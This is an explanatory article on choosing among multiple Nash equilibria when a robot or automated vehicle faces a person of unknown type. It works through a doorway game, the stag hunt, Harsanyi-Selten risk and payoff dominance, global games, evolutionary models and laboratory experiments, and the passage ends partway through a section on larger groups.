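# Choosing among several Nash equilibria when the partner is a person of unknown type

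## Why is it a problem that a game has several equilibria?

Equilibrium selection is the problem of deciding which stable outcome the players of a game will reach, or should aim for, when the game has more than one. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Engineers who build robots and self-driving cars also face this problem, because a machine that shares a road, a corridor or a workbench with people often has two reasonable ways of sharing it, and a stranger may expect the one the machine doesn't choose.

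### Players, payoffs and equilibria at a narrow door

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs. Each combination of actions gives every player a payoff, which is a number that measures how much that player likes the outcome.

Suppose that a robot and a person reach a narrow door from opposite sides at the same moment. Each can go or wait. In this doorway game the payoffs are as follows, with the robot's first:

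| | Person goes | Person waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 2 |
| **Robot waits** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the doorway game, going first is worth 3, going second is worth 2, a standoff in front of the empty doorway is worth 0, and a collision is worth -10. The numbers are arbitrary, but the setting is a real concern in robotics. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) includes a narrow doorway among its test scenarios and requires the robot to wait outside if the human arrives first. That rule doesn't settle the doorway game, where neither arrives first. *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (2021) looks at signals a robot can give when it yields at a doorway or bottleneck, because pedestrians have no prior idea of how these robots behave.

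The robot and the person are playing a general-sum game, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss, unlike in a zero-sum game such as chess or two-player poker. Both want to avoid a collision and a standoff, and they disagree only about who should go first.

A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff for that player, given what the other player does. If the person waits, the robot's best response is to go (a payoff of 3 rather than 0). If the person goes, the robot's best response is to wait (2 rather than −10). The same holds for the person with the roles swapped.

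A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Put differently, everyone's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. Checking the four cells of the table takes a moment:

- Robot goes, person waits: the robot would drop from 3 to 0 by waiting, and the person from 2 to −10 by going. This is an equilibrium.
- Robot waits, person goes: the same reasoning applies with the roles swapped, so this is an equilibrium too.
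- Both wait: either player could move from 0 to 3 by going, so this is not an equilibrium.
- Both go: either player could move from −10 to 2 by waiting, so this is not an equilibrium either.

The game therefore has two pure equilibria, "pure" because each player takes one action for certain. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomise. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium as long as players may randomise. To find the mixed one here, let *q* be the probability that the person goes. The robot's average payoffs are:

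- from going: −10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 13*q*
- from waiting: 2*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 2*q*

A player will randomise only between actions with equal expected payoffs, so 3 − 13*q* = 2*q*, which gives *q* = 0.2. The game is symmetric, so the robot also goes with probability 0.2, and each player's expected payoff is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Oddly, the robot's payoffs determine the person's probability of going, because that probability has to leave the robot indifferent between its two actions.

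The mixed equilibrium is a very poor way to share a door. Both players wait 64% of the time, they collide 4% of the time, and one goes while the other waits only 32% of the time. Each player gets 0.4 on average, while even the player who goes second in a pure equilibrium gets 2.

The number 0.2 is also useful as the robot's decision threshold. The robot should go only if it thinks the probability *q* that the person goes is below 0.2. At *q* = 0.1, the expected payoff is 1.7 for going and 0.2 for waiting. At *q* = 0.3, it is −0.9 for going and 0.6 for waiting, so a robot that is 70% sure the person will hang back should still wait. The threshold depends heavily on how bad a collision is. If a collision gives the robot a payoff of −*c*, the threshold is 3/(5 + *c*), which is 0.5 for a harmless bump (*c* = 1) and a little under 0.03 for *c* = 100.

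### When the two players follow different equilibria

From all of this, the robot can work out what to do once it knows what the person will do, but not which equilibrium the person has in mind. If each player follows the equilibrium where they go first, both go and both get −10. If each player follows the equilibrium where the other goes first, both wait and both get 0. Both outcomes are examples of equilibrium mismatch, which happens when the players follow different equilibria.

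Each player in these stories did their part in a real equilibrium, so by the definition of equilibrium, none of them made a mistake. Asking only that players be rational does not help either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that a strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief that the player could reasonably hold about an opponent who reasons the same way. In the doorway game, going is a best response to "they will wait", waiting is a best response to "they will go", and each belief is reasonable because the opponent can reason the same way. Two rational players could therefore end up in any cell of the table, including the collision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the equilibrium concept "loses much of its appeal" once there are several equilibria. Predicting a particular one requires some process that leads all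 players to expect it, and the payoff table does not include one.

The standoff is the milder kind of mismatch. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video of two driverless cars sitting motionless at a junction, with traffic building up behind one of them, until one finally makes its turn. Neither car had a human driver and Waymo gave the paper no explanation, so the video only illustrates what "both wait" looks like. It also shows that real encounters go on for a while, which the table leaves out. Players who are stuck can watch each other and try again, which they can't do after a collision.

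The same problem arises in more complex settings in robotics. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) studies two arms that pick up and place objects on a shared surface, each with its own goal. In its example there are two equilibria, and each lets a different arm reach its goal first. A collision is likely if each agent chooses the equilibrium that favours it. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot and two people crossing an open space, where every pair that meets must settle on which side to pass. According to the paper, the outcome may be very bad for everyone if agents follow different equilibria. This can happen even when one equilibrium is best for all, because it may be too optimistic to expect the others to find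 it.

### Why chess and poker programs can ignore the problem

Much of the early theory, and many of the famous game-playing programs, dealt with two-player zero-sum games. These games can also have several equilibria, but this is harmless because each player can take a strategy from any equilibrium and the resulting combination will also be an equilibrium. Nash called this property interchangeability. He called a game "solvable" if its equilibria have it, and noted that two-player zero-sum games are always solvable.

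Suppose a zero-sum game has two equilibria, (*A*, *a*) and (*B*, *b*), where capital letters are the first player's strategies. The first player's payoffs in them are *v* and *w*, respectively. Now suppose the players mismatch, so that the first plays *A* and the second plays *b*.

1. Since *B* is a best response to *b*, playing *A* against *b* cannot pay the first player more than *w*.
2. Since *a* is the second player's best response to *A*, and the second player wants the first player's payoff to be low, playing *b* instead cannot push that payoff below *v*.
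3. So the mismatch pays the first player at least *v* and at most *w*, which means that *v* is no larger than *w*.
4. The opposite mismatch, *B* against *a*, shows in the same way that *w* is no larger than *v*.

Therefore *v* = *w*, and the mismatched pair gives that payoff. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the mismatched pair is also an equilibrium.

Steps 2 and 4 assume that hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself. That isn't true in the doorway game, so the argument fails there. Combining one player's strategy from one pure equilibrium with the other player's strategy from the other gives "both go" or "both wait", and neither is an equilibrium.

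Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, shows that in two-player zero-sum games the equilibrium strategies are exactly the maximin strategies, the ones that do best against the worst possible opponent. A program that finds any equilibrium can therefore play its part against anybody and be sure of getting at least the value of the game. This guarantee fails in other games, where Schmid notes that players who select different equilibria can end up with a result that is arbitrarily bad for both. The problem can also arise in zero-sum games with three players, because any two-player general-sum game can be turned into one by adding a player who has no actions and whose payoff brings the total to zero.

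In the doorway game, a worst-case guarantee is worth little. The most the robot can guarantee itself, whatever the person does, is an average of 0.4, which it gets by going with probability 2/15. That is a fifth of what it would get by standing aside for someone who walks through. The mixed equilibrium strategy guarantees even less, since a robot that goes with probability 0.2 averages −0.4 against a person who always goes.

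### How much do the players disagree?

Games with several equilibria differ in what stands in the way of agreement, and the usual examples sort them fairly well.

In a pure coordination game, the players have no conflict. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor don't care whether they pass on the left or on the right, as long as they choose compatible sides. In one of the small examples in Nash, which has this form, both players get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. The payoffs give neither player a reason to prefer one matching pair to the other, so only something other than the payoffs, such as a convention about which side to keep to, can help them coordinate.

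The stag hunt adds a difference in quality between the equilibria. Two hunters have lost sight of each other, and each must decide whether to keep after the stag, which takes two, or settle for a hare. With the first number for the row player:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. They agree that the stag is better, but doubt about each other holds them back, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while one who hunts hare gets at least 2. If only one hunts hare, that hunter gets 3, more than the 2 that each gets when both do. Theorists call the equilibrium that is best for everyone "payoff-dominant" and the one that is safer under doubt "risk-dominant", and they have argued at length over which should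 take precedence.

In the remaining kind of game, the players rank the equilibria differently. In the standard example, the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but each prefers a different entertainment. Another of Nash's examples has this structure, with payoffs of (1, 2) at one equilibrium and (2, 1) at another. He classed it as unsolvable, but added that "empirical tests show a tendency" towards one of the two. So there was already a hint in 1951 that people select an equilibrium even where the theory gives no way to choose one.

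In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. The doorway game has features of both games. As in chicken, the players must take opposite actions and can end up in a disaster. But a driver who swerves alone in chicken is worse off than if both had swerved, whereas a player who waits alone at the door gets 2 instead of the 0 they would get if both waited. A robot that always gives way therefore loses only one point per encounter, provided that the person actually goes.

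### What can be unknown about the person?

A robot that knew its partner's habits could choose its action directly from the table, but it usually knows very little about its partner. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) says that an automated vehicle has no direct access to other road users' intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres, and must infer them from motion, context and traffic rules. "Partner type" is a label for whatever is hidden about a partner and governs their play. The label covers at least three kinds of ignorance, which are easy to confuse.

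The person may not value the outcomes as the table assumes. A person might hate a robot cutting in front of them so much that waiting while it passes is worth −11 to them instead of 2. Going is then their best action whatever the robot does, so the game has a single equilibrium, in which the person goes first. The robot's uncertainty here is about which game it is in, and resolving that may remove the selection problem.

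**Unknown expected equilibrium.** The robot may know the payoffs exactly and still not know whether the person expects to go first or second. Peters and colleagues stress that this uncertainty about what the other player will do, called strategic uncertainty, remains even when everyone's objectives are known. Bansal and colleagues distinguish their work from an earlier driving model by Schwarting and co-authors in the same way. Both infer a "personality" for the human, but the driving model treats it as part of the human's costs, whereas Bansal and colleagues use it to choose between equilibria.

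**Unknown way of reasoning.** The person may not be playing any equilibrium. They may respond to incentives only noisily, follow a habit, or not be paying attention. They may also reason defensively, like one of the simulated characters in Bansal and colleagues, which assumes that the other agent wants to make its outcome as bad as possible. At the door, a defensive person waits, because the worst payoff from waiting is 0 and the worst from going is −10. If both people are defensive, they both wait indefinitely, which is not an equilibrium.

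The distinction hardly matters for a single decision, because the robot only needs to compare 0.2 with the probability that the person will go, whatever their type. It matters once the robot tries to learn. If a person walks through the door ahead of it, what the robot should predict from this depends on why they went first. If they were in a hurry, they will probably do it again at the next door. If they were following a norm that whoever is nearer goes first, they will wait next time if the robot is nearer. If they never noticed the robot, the episode is almost no evidence of how they respond to robots.

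In practice, payoffs can be hard to separate from expectations about which equilibrium people will play. Peters and colleagues give the example of a person walking straight at a robot whose model treats passing left and passing right as equally good. Real people may have a cultural preference for one side, which could count as either a payoff missing from the model or an expectation about the equilibrium. A robot that infers the equilibrium will handle the preference in either case.

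A minor traffic accident illustrates these kinds of ignorance. On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving Lexus cars hit the side of a bus in Mountain View, California. DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016) reports that the car had been preparing to turn right when it detected sandbags around a storm drain, and that nobody was injured. The car let several vehicles pass, then moved back towards the centre of the lane at about two miles per hour as the bus came up from behind at about 15. According to Claims Journal (2016), the car's software had predicted that the bus would yield, and the test driver, who saw the bus in the mirror, expected the same.

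Google's account of the crash, quoted in the Inquirer's *Google self-driving car collides with bus*, is almost a definition of equilibrium mismatch: "we can imagine the bus driver assumed we were going to stay put." The car could have merged while the bus slowed, or stayed where it was while the bus passed, and either arrangement would have worked. Government Technology's *For the first time, Google admits partial blame for self-driving car crash* reports that the company called the incident a classic example of the negotiation that is a normal part of driving.

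That account is Google's guess about what the bus driver was thinking. The facts would fit a driver who expected the car to stay put, one who was reluctant to brake, or one who never thought of the car as negotiating at all. Google did not need to know which was true to change its software, which it updated to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield. In terms of the doorway example, Google raised the probability it assigned to this kind of partner going.

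## Can the payoffs alone settle which equilibrium to play?

A rule that picked one equilibrium for every payoff table would prevent mismatches if both players knew the rule and trusted each other to use it. Harsanyi and Selten worked on such a rule for all finite games in *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games* (1984), and published the complete theory as a book in 1988. According to van Damme's survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), the theory is based on three requirements: it must recommend exactly one strategy to each player, no player may gain by departing from the recommendation while the others follow it, and the recommendation may depend only on the mathematical structure of the game.

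The requirement that a solution depend only on the game's structure excludes facts such as who went first yesterday or which side people in this town keep to, unless they change a payoff. A game that is symmetric between the players must also get a symmetric solution, which will matter in the door example.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In the stag hunt from the previous section, both hunters prefer the equilibrium in which they both hunt stag to any other, so it is payoff-dominant. Each hunter's payoff is 4 in that equilibrium, compared with 2 when both hunt hare.

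Risk dominance depends instead on how much doubt an equilibrium can survive. Let *p* be the probability that the partner hunts stag. The average payoffs are:

- from hunting stag: 4*p*
- from hunting hare: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Hunting stag is a best response only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p*, the probability that the partner hunts stag, must be at least 2/3. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so sets *p* at 1/2, expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare. That makes the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. Hare remains a best response until the probability that the partner hunts stag passes 2/3, while stag remains one only until the probability that the partner hunts hare passes 1/3. These two thresholds are the sizes of the actions' basins of attraction.

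Harsanyi and Selten originally defined risk dominance by what each player would lose by deviating alone. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium drops from 2 to 0, a loss of 2, and one who leaves the stag equilibrium drops from 4 to 3, a loss of 1. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 4 for hare and 1 for stag, and the equilibrium with the larger product, hare, is risk dominant. In a symmetric game this always agrees with the test at *p* = 1/2. The product also works for games in which the players have different payoffs and therefore different thresholds.

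Multiplying losses may look arbitrary, but for games with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria (where any deviation costs something), only this ranking satisfies four axioms that van Damme sets out:

- For any two equilibria, either one dominates the other or they tie.
- If the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria, the equilibria tie.
- The ranking depends only on the players' best responses.
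- Making an equilibrium more attractive to one player, with all else equal, cannot hurt its rank, and breaks a tie in its favour.

Payoff dominance violates the axiom about best responses. Suppose a benefactor pays each hunter 3 whenever the *other* hunter goes for hare. Hunters cannot affect their own bonus, so hunting stag is still a best response only if *p* is at least 2/3, and hare is still risk-dominant. But both hunting hare now pays 5 each, against 4 each for both hunting stag, so the bonus has made the hare equilibrium payoff-dominant as well, without changing anyone's best response.

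When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, because they thought rational players can rely on each other to pursue what is best for all. Van Damme finds their arguments less than compelling, and reports that they had doubts themselves, prompted by Robert Aumann's argument about players talking before the game. A hunter who secretly plans to hunt hare still wants the partner to hunt stag, since that raises the hare hunter's payoff from 2 to 3. Both stag hunters and hare hunters would therefore propose hunting stag, so the partner learns nothing from the proposal. Harsanyi and Selten concluded that payoff dominance works only if the players treat it as part of rationality from the start. In 1995 Harsanyi proposed a new version of the theory that used no payoff comparisons.

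### The tracing procedure

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten needed a more general method than a threshold, and they also wanted to explain how uncertain players could reason their way to a firm expectation. Their tracing procedure starts from a shared prior over strategies and gradually shifts weight from that prior to the players' actual plans.

In the stag hunt, each hunter imagines that the partner already knows which equilibrium is the solution, and assigns some probability *z* to its being the stag equilibrium. A hunter with *z* above 2/3 would hunt stag. The partner doesn't know *z* and treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the partner expects this hunter to hunt stag with probability 1/3. Both hunters can do this calculation about each other, so the prior they share is that each hunts stag with probability 1/3.

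Let *t* be a number that rises from 0 to 1. Each hunter values an action by averaging two payoffs, with weight 1 − *t* on the payoff if the partner plays according to the prior and weight *t* on the payoff if the partner follows their current plan. At *t* = 0 only the prior matters, so stag is worth 1.33 and hare 2.33, and both hunters plan to hunt hare. As *t* rises, each gives more weight to the other's plan to hunt hare, which makes stag even less attractive. Neither changes plan, so at *t* = 1 they are at the hare equilibrium, which the simpler test also selects.

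The procedure does more when the prior leads the players to plan different actions. Suppose the prior has Ann hunting stag with probability 0.5 and Bob with probability 0.9. Ann expects Bob to hunt stag and plans to do the same, while Bob doubts Ann and plans to hunt hare. As *t* rises, one of them has to switch. Bob's plan makes Ann switch to hare at about *t* = 0.26. Bob would have switched to stag at about *t* = 0.33, but Ann has already switched by then, so they both end up hunting hare. If the prior had put Ann at 0.6, Bob would have switched first, at about *t* = 0.17, and they would both have ended up hunting stag.

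The selected equilibrium therefore depends in large part on the prior. Harsanyi and Selten derive theirs from the payoffs by treating all values of *z* as equally likely, which is a natural way to express ignorance but uses no evidence about hunters. If Ann and Bob started with different priors, the tracing procedure could lead each of them to a different equilibrium.

### Noisy information about the payoffs

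van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, arrive at risk dominance without a prior over strategies. They assume instead that the players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a known class of games, and each player observes the result with a small error. For games with two players and two actions, they prove that as the error shrinks towards zero, repeatedly eliminating actions that can't be best responses leaves each player with the risk-dominant one.

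Van Damme analyzes a stag hunt in which the value of hares varies. If both hunters hunt hare, each gets *x*, and a lone hare hunter gets *x* + 1. A stag hunter still gets 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. With *x* = 2 this is the usual game. The hunters consider all values of *x* between −1 and 4 equally likely, and each observes *x* with a small independent error. Hunting stag is a best response only if the partner does so with probability at least *x*/3.

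1. If *x* is above 3, hare is better whatever the partner does. A hunter who observes a value safely above 3 will therefore hunt hare.
2. Take a hunter whose observation is right at that cutoff. The partner's observation is equally likely to be higher or lower, and if it is higher the partner will certainly hunt hare. The chance that the partner hunts stag is therefore at most 1/2, and stag needs a chance of nearly 1. This hunter should hunt hare too, and so should anyone with an observation slightly lower.
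3. That lowers the cutoff, and the same argument applies at the new one. It keeps working as long as *x*/3 is more than 1/2, so the cutoff falls until it reaches 1.5.
4. The argument also runs upwards. Below *x* = 0, stag is better whatever the partner does, and a hunter at that cutoff believes that the partner hunts stag with probability at least 1/2. This cutoff rises as long as *x*/3 is less than 1/2, so it stops at 1.5 as well.

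Hunters hunt hare if they observe a value above 1.5 and stag if they observe one below it, so they hunt hare in the usual stag hunt, where *x* = 2. A hunter who observes 2 when errors are at most 0.1 knows that *x* is well below 3 and that the partner knows this too. But the partner might have observed a slightly higher value and worry about a hunter who observes one higher still. This chain of worries continues up to values where hare is the only sensible choice.

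The result gets weaker in larger games. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner) extends it to any number of players and actions, as long as a player's incentive to take a higher action grows when others do. Elimination still leaves a single strategy for each player, but which one may depend on fine details of the noise. The noise argument and the tracing procedure can also disagree. Van Damme considers a stag hunt with *n* hunters, in which a stag hunter gets 1 if everyone hunts stag and nothing otherwise, while a hare is worth *x* for certain. With three hunters, tracing selects the stag when *x* is below about 0.38, but the noise argument selects it only when *x* is below 1/3. At *x* = 0.35, tracing therefore selects the stag and the noise argument selects the hare.

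### Tests of the noise theory in the laboratory

Harrison writes in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* that experiments strongly support selection by noisy information. The evidence that people select an equilibrium for the reason the theory gives is much weaker.

Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, gave each subject a noisy signal of the true payoffs in a coordination game where only one set of strategies survives repeated elimination. On average, the outcome of these strategies matches the risk-dominant equilibrium. The subjects converged to these strategies, but only with enough experience. The data and the subjects' comments suggested to the researchers that people were learning from results rather than working through the elimination in their heads, which would have led them to play this way from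 the beginning.

To check this, they ran another noisy game in which learning and earlier experiments pointed to different behaviour. In some sessions, play did not converge to the equilibrium within 50 periods. They also ran both games with the payoffs known exactly, and the results were similar. This supports risk dominance as a description of behaviour but counts against the noise explanation, because subjects behaved in much the same way when there was no noise to start the elimination.

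Rigos (2022) ran two versions of a two-player investment game that differed only in a small visual detail. One version prompted participants to vary their probability of investing smoothly with the state that determined the payoffs, and the other prompted them to switch abruptly. Participants with smooth strategies played the risk-dominant equilibrium on average, as the theory predicts, while those with abrupt strategies came closer to the payoff-dominant one. The theory allows several equilibria in the abrupt case, but Rigos found no support for this. The experiment suggests that payoffs alone do not settle which equilibrium people play, since a change in the display moved participants from one towards another.

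### Rare mistakes in a population

Players might also reach an equilibrium without reasoning about each other. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) models a game that different people play over and over. Each player knows only some of what earlier players did, usually chooses a best response to that, and occasionally makes a mistake. The population tends to settle into a convention, an equilibrium that its members follow because they expect each other to. Mistakes sometimes move the population from one convention to another. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time in one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable.

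*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) analyses a similar model in which more successful strategies spread through a finite population while random mutations continue. In symmetric two-action games like the stag hunt, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives in the long run.

To see why, suppose 30 hunters each choose the better action given what the whole population did last time, and the tipping point is 2/3 of them hunting stag. If all of them hunt stag, 10 must switch to hare by mistake in the same round to reach that point. If all of them hunt hare, 20 must switch to stag by mistake in one round. When each hunter errs with probability 0.1, exactly 10 mistakes happen about once in 2,700 rounds, and exactly 20 about once in ten trillion. The population will therefore switch from stag to hare fairly soon and then practically never switch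 back.

But the same arithmetic makes it hard to apply the result to real people. The theorems describe what happens as the error rate approaches zero, and the waiting times then grow without bound. With an error rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the 10 mistakes needed to upset the stag convention would happen about once in four trillion rounds. A population that started with stag would in practice stay there, so its history would be a better guide than the theorem.

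Which convention lasts also depends on the assumptions about mistakes and learning. If people err more often under one convention than the other, the convention that takes more mistakes to leave won't necessarily last. And if players imitate whoever is doing well instead of choosing best responses, the payoff-dominant equilibrium may survive.

### Back to the doorway

These theories mostly agree about the two-player stag hunt, apart from the early preference for payoff dominance. The doorway game is harder to settle with them. Each player prefers the pure equilibrium in which they go first, so neither equilibrium is payoff-dominant.

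Risk dominance doesn't separate them either. In the equilibrium where the robot goes first, the robot would lose 3 by waiting and the person would lose 12 by going, which gives a product of 36. In the other equilibrium the two losses are swapped, so the product is the same. One of the axioms behind risk dominance requires this tie in any symmetric game where the players prefer different equilibria, whatever the exact payoffs.

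When equilibria tie, Harsanyi and Selten run the tracing procedure from a prior halfway between them. Here, each player initially assumes the other will go with probability 0.5. Going then averages −3.5 and waiting averages 1, so both players at first plan to wait. As *t* rises, each gives more weight to the other's plan to wait, and at *t* = 0.6 going becomes as good as waiting.

From that point one player could go while the other waits, but the payoffs give no reason to choose which one goes. The basic version of the procedure therefore fails to give a single answer there. A refined version, which adds a small penalty for making any action too unlikely, always gives a single answer and treats the players alike, so both start to randomise. Each player's probability of going rises from 0 at *t* = 0.6 to 0.125 at *t* = 0.8 and 0.2 at *t* = 1.

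The result is the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player only 0.4. Van Damme notes that the theory also prescribes the mixed equilibrium in the battle of the sexes. The outcome is so poor because the theory must select a single equilibrium without favouring any player.

A small asymmetry would break the tie, but sometimes with a result that few robot designers would want and few pedestrians would expect. If the person is in a hurry and going first is worth 4 to them instead of 3, the products are 48 for the person going first and 36 for the robot going first, so the person goes first, which seems reasonable. But suppose the only difference is that a collision is worse for the person, at −20, than for the robot, at −10. The product for the robot going first is now 3 × 22 = 66, against 36 for the person going first. Risk dominance then selects the robot going first because the person would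 lose more from a collision.

Selection through noisy information relies on the same asymmetries. Suppose that going first is worth 3 + *x* to the robot and 3 − *x* to the person, that both observe *x* with a slight error, and that *x* is occasionally so extreme that one of them would rather not go first at all. Then iterated elimination of dominated strategies leaves only the equilibrium in which whoever gains more from going first does so, except when *x* is so close to zero that the errors determine the outcome. At *x* = 0, the theory doesn't select either equilibrium.

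Mistakes in a population don't select an equilibrium either, as long as the two sides are alike. In a single population with no fixed roles, going pays better when fewer than 20% go, and waiting pays better when more do. The share who go therefore drifts towards 20%, and everyone averages 0.4 again. If robots and people form separate populations, "people first" and "robots first" are both stable conventions. The quickest way out of "people first" is for 20% of the robots to go by mistake, because people then do better to wait, and the quickest way out of "robots first" is for 20% of the people to make the same mistake. With equal numbers and equal error rates, the two conventions are equally hard to leave.

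### A partner who has not adopted the theory

Everything so far assumes that both players behave as the theory describes. A robot can adopt any of these rules, but the person across the doorway probably doesn't know them.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory assumes that it is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Without that, players have no justification for following it. A robot that hunts stag because stag is payoff-dominant gets nothing if its partner expects it to hunt hare and so hunts hare. A robot that plays the mixed equilibrium at the door loses on average against a person who always goes.

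The theory also prevents players from learning what the other has in mind. Suppose that one player in the battle of the sexes turned down a safe payoff in order to play. This suggests that the player is aiming for the equilibrium they prefer. But van Damme points out that if the theory makes it common knowledge that the two will play the mixed equilibrium once the safe payoff is refused, the other player has to treat the refusal as a mistake. At a doorway, this would mean ignoring some of the most useful evidence available, such as a person walking up to the narrow door when they could easily have taken another route.

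Van Damme reports a result by Norde and co-authors (1996) that makes the difficulty more general. One reasonable requirement is that if some players have committed to their part of a solution, the solution should still be right for everyone else. No theory can meet this requirement and still discard any equilibria if it always recommends something and has a lone decision-maker maximise their payoff. This is because any equilibrium of a game can be embedded in a larger game where it is the only equilibrium. A selection theory has to choose it there, and if the extra players then commit to their parts, the requirement forces the theory to accept it in the original game as well.

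Risk dominance relies less on the partner. A robot that knows nothing about what the partner will do can apply the test alone, by assuming the partner is equally likely to take either action and choosing the action with the higher expected payoff. In the doorway game this test favours waiting, which is sensible for a single player. But if the person uses the same test, both wait, which isn't an equilibrium. The test therefore doesn't select an equilibrium, and its 50% assumption is only a placeholder for an estimate of what this particular person will do.

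The global games argument assumes that the partner reasons through many rounds of elimination. In the noisy stag hunt with errors of up to 0.1, the cutoff starts at 3.1, and one round lowers it to 2.94 and another to 2.81. It takes about fifteen rounds to get below 2, so a hunter who observes 2 has to trust the partner to reason through roughly that many. Smaller errors require more rounds, and the theorem is about errors that shrink to zero. Subjects who needed experience to converge were probably not reasoning this way.

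The population models don't require such reasoning, but they do assume a partner who has learned from the same history. A robot new to a town does not share that history. The models describe which convention is likely to last over a very long time, but the robot needs to know which one the townspeople follow now. It can find that out only by observing them or by asking somebody who has.

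## How do people choose among equilibria?

Economists have been running experiments on games with several equilibria since around 1990, mostly by paying students according to what they and an anonymous partner choose. The experiments show how often strangers end up at the same equilibrium and what helps them get there, but a robot can't learn from them which customs the people in its town follow.

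### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments, with 18 treatments and 970 subjects. To compare games with different payoffs, they reduced each game's payoff table to two losses, each expressed as a fraction of what a player gains when both players hunt stag instead of both hunting hare.

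- Λ (capital lambda) is the loss from leaving the stag equilibrium alone.
- λ (small lambda) is the loss from leaving the hare equilibrium alone.

The basin of attraction of stag is Λ/(Λ + λ). In the stag hunt from the earlier sections, with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, hunting stag together yields 2 more than hunting hare together. A player who deviates alone loses 1 from the stag equilibrium and 2 from the hare equilibrium. Dividing these losses by the gain of 2 gives Λ = 1/2 and λ = 1, so the basin is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, as before.

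By the eighth period, the share of subjects hunting stag ranged from 0% to 90% across the 14 treatments where the basin of stag is below 1/2, and from 0% to 100% across individual sessions of those treatments. This fits neither payoff dominance, under which everyone would hunt stag in all 18 treatments, nor risk dominance, under which nobody would in these 14. Risk dominance predicted behaviour better in the two treatments where it favoured stag, since almost everyone there hunted stag by period 8. Some of the spread among games with a basin of 1/5 seems to come from the matching rules, because subjects hunted stag more often in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

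Most of the older games had basins between 1/5 and 1/3, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. In each of 15 periods, 70 students at Brown University saw sixteen stag hunts on one screen and chose an action in each, with a new partner every period. These are the results for six of the sixteen games:

| Basin of stag | Hunted stag, period 1 | Hunted stag, period 15 |
|---|---|---|
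| 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.33 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

Subjects generally hunt stag more often when its basin of attraction is larger, and experience strengthens this relationship. But half of the subjects ended up hunting stag in a game with a basin of 0.20, a larger share than in a game with a basin of 0.53, where stag is risk-dominant. Groups playing the same game also diverged. With a basin of 0.57, more than 90% of the subjects in one session came to hunt stag, but fewer than 20% did in another.

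Risk aversion doesn't explain these results. Another 70 students earned points that counted as percentage chances of winning $35, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk. They behaved almost exactly like the first 70.

The presence of other games had a much larger effect. Subjects who played only one of the sixteen games in every period hunted stag far more often. In a game with a basin of 0.38, stag fell to 20% among students who saw it with the fifteen others, but rose with experience to a high level among those who saw it alone, even though hare is risk-dominant. Having more actions to think about doesn't seem to be the reason, because subjects who played a single game with five actions behaved like those who played one with two. The neighbouring games on the screen did affect choices, at least at first, with subjects hunting stag more often in period 1 if those games had large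 basins.

Two experiments produced very different results for stag hunts with a basin of 1/3. In the sixteen-game experiment, a game with that basin ended at 10% stag. In an older experiment by Straub, nine out of ten people hunted stag in period 8. Straub's figure comes from one session with ten people, so it deserves little weight on its own, but results from the students who played a single game in the newer experiment support it.

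### Larger groups

Coordinating on the best equilibrium gets harder with more players. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 people play a minimum-effort game, in which each person picks a number from 1 to 7. According to the payoffs that Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reproduce, each player earned

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

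If everybody picks the same number, nobody gains by changing alone, so the game has seven pure equilibria. The best one, where everybody picks 7, pays each player 1.30, and the worst, where everybody picks 1, pays 0.70. The groups played ten times and quickly moved to the worst equilibrium. Several other research teams got the same result with groups of 6 to 14.

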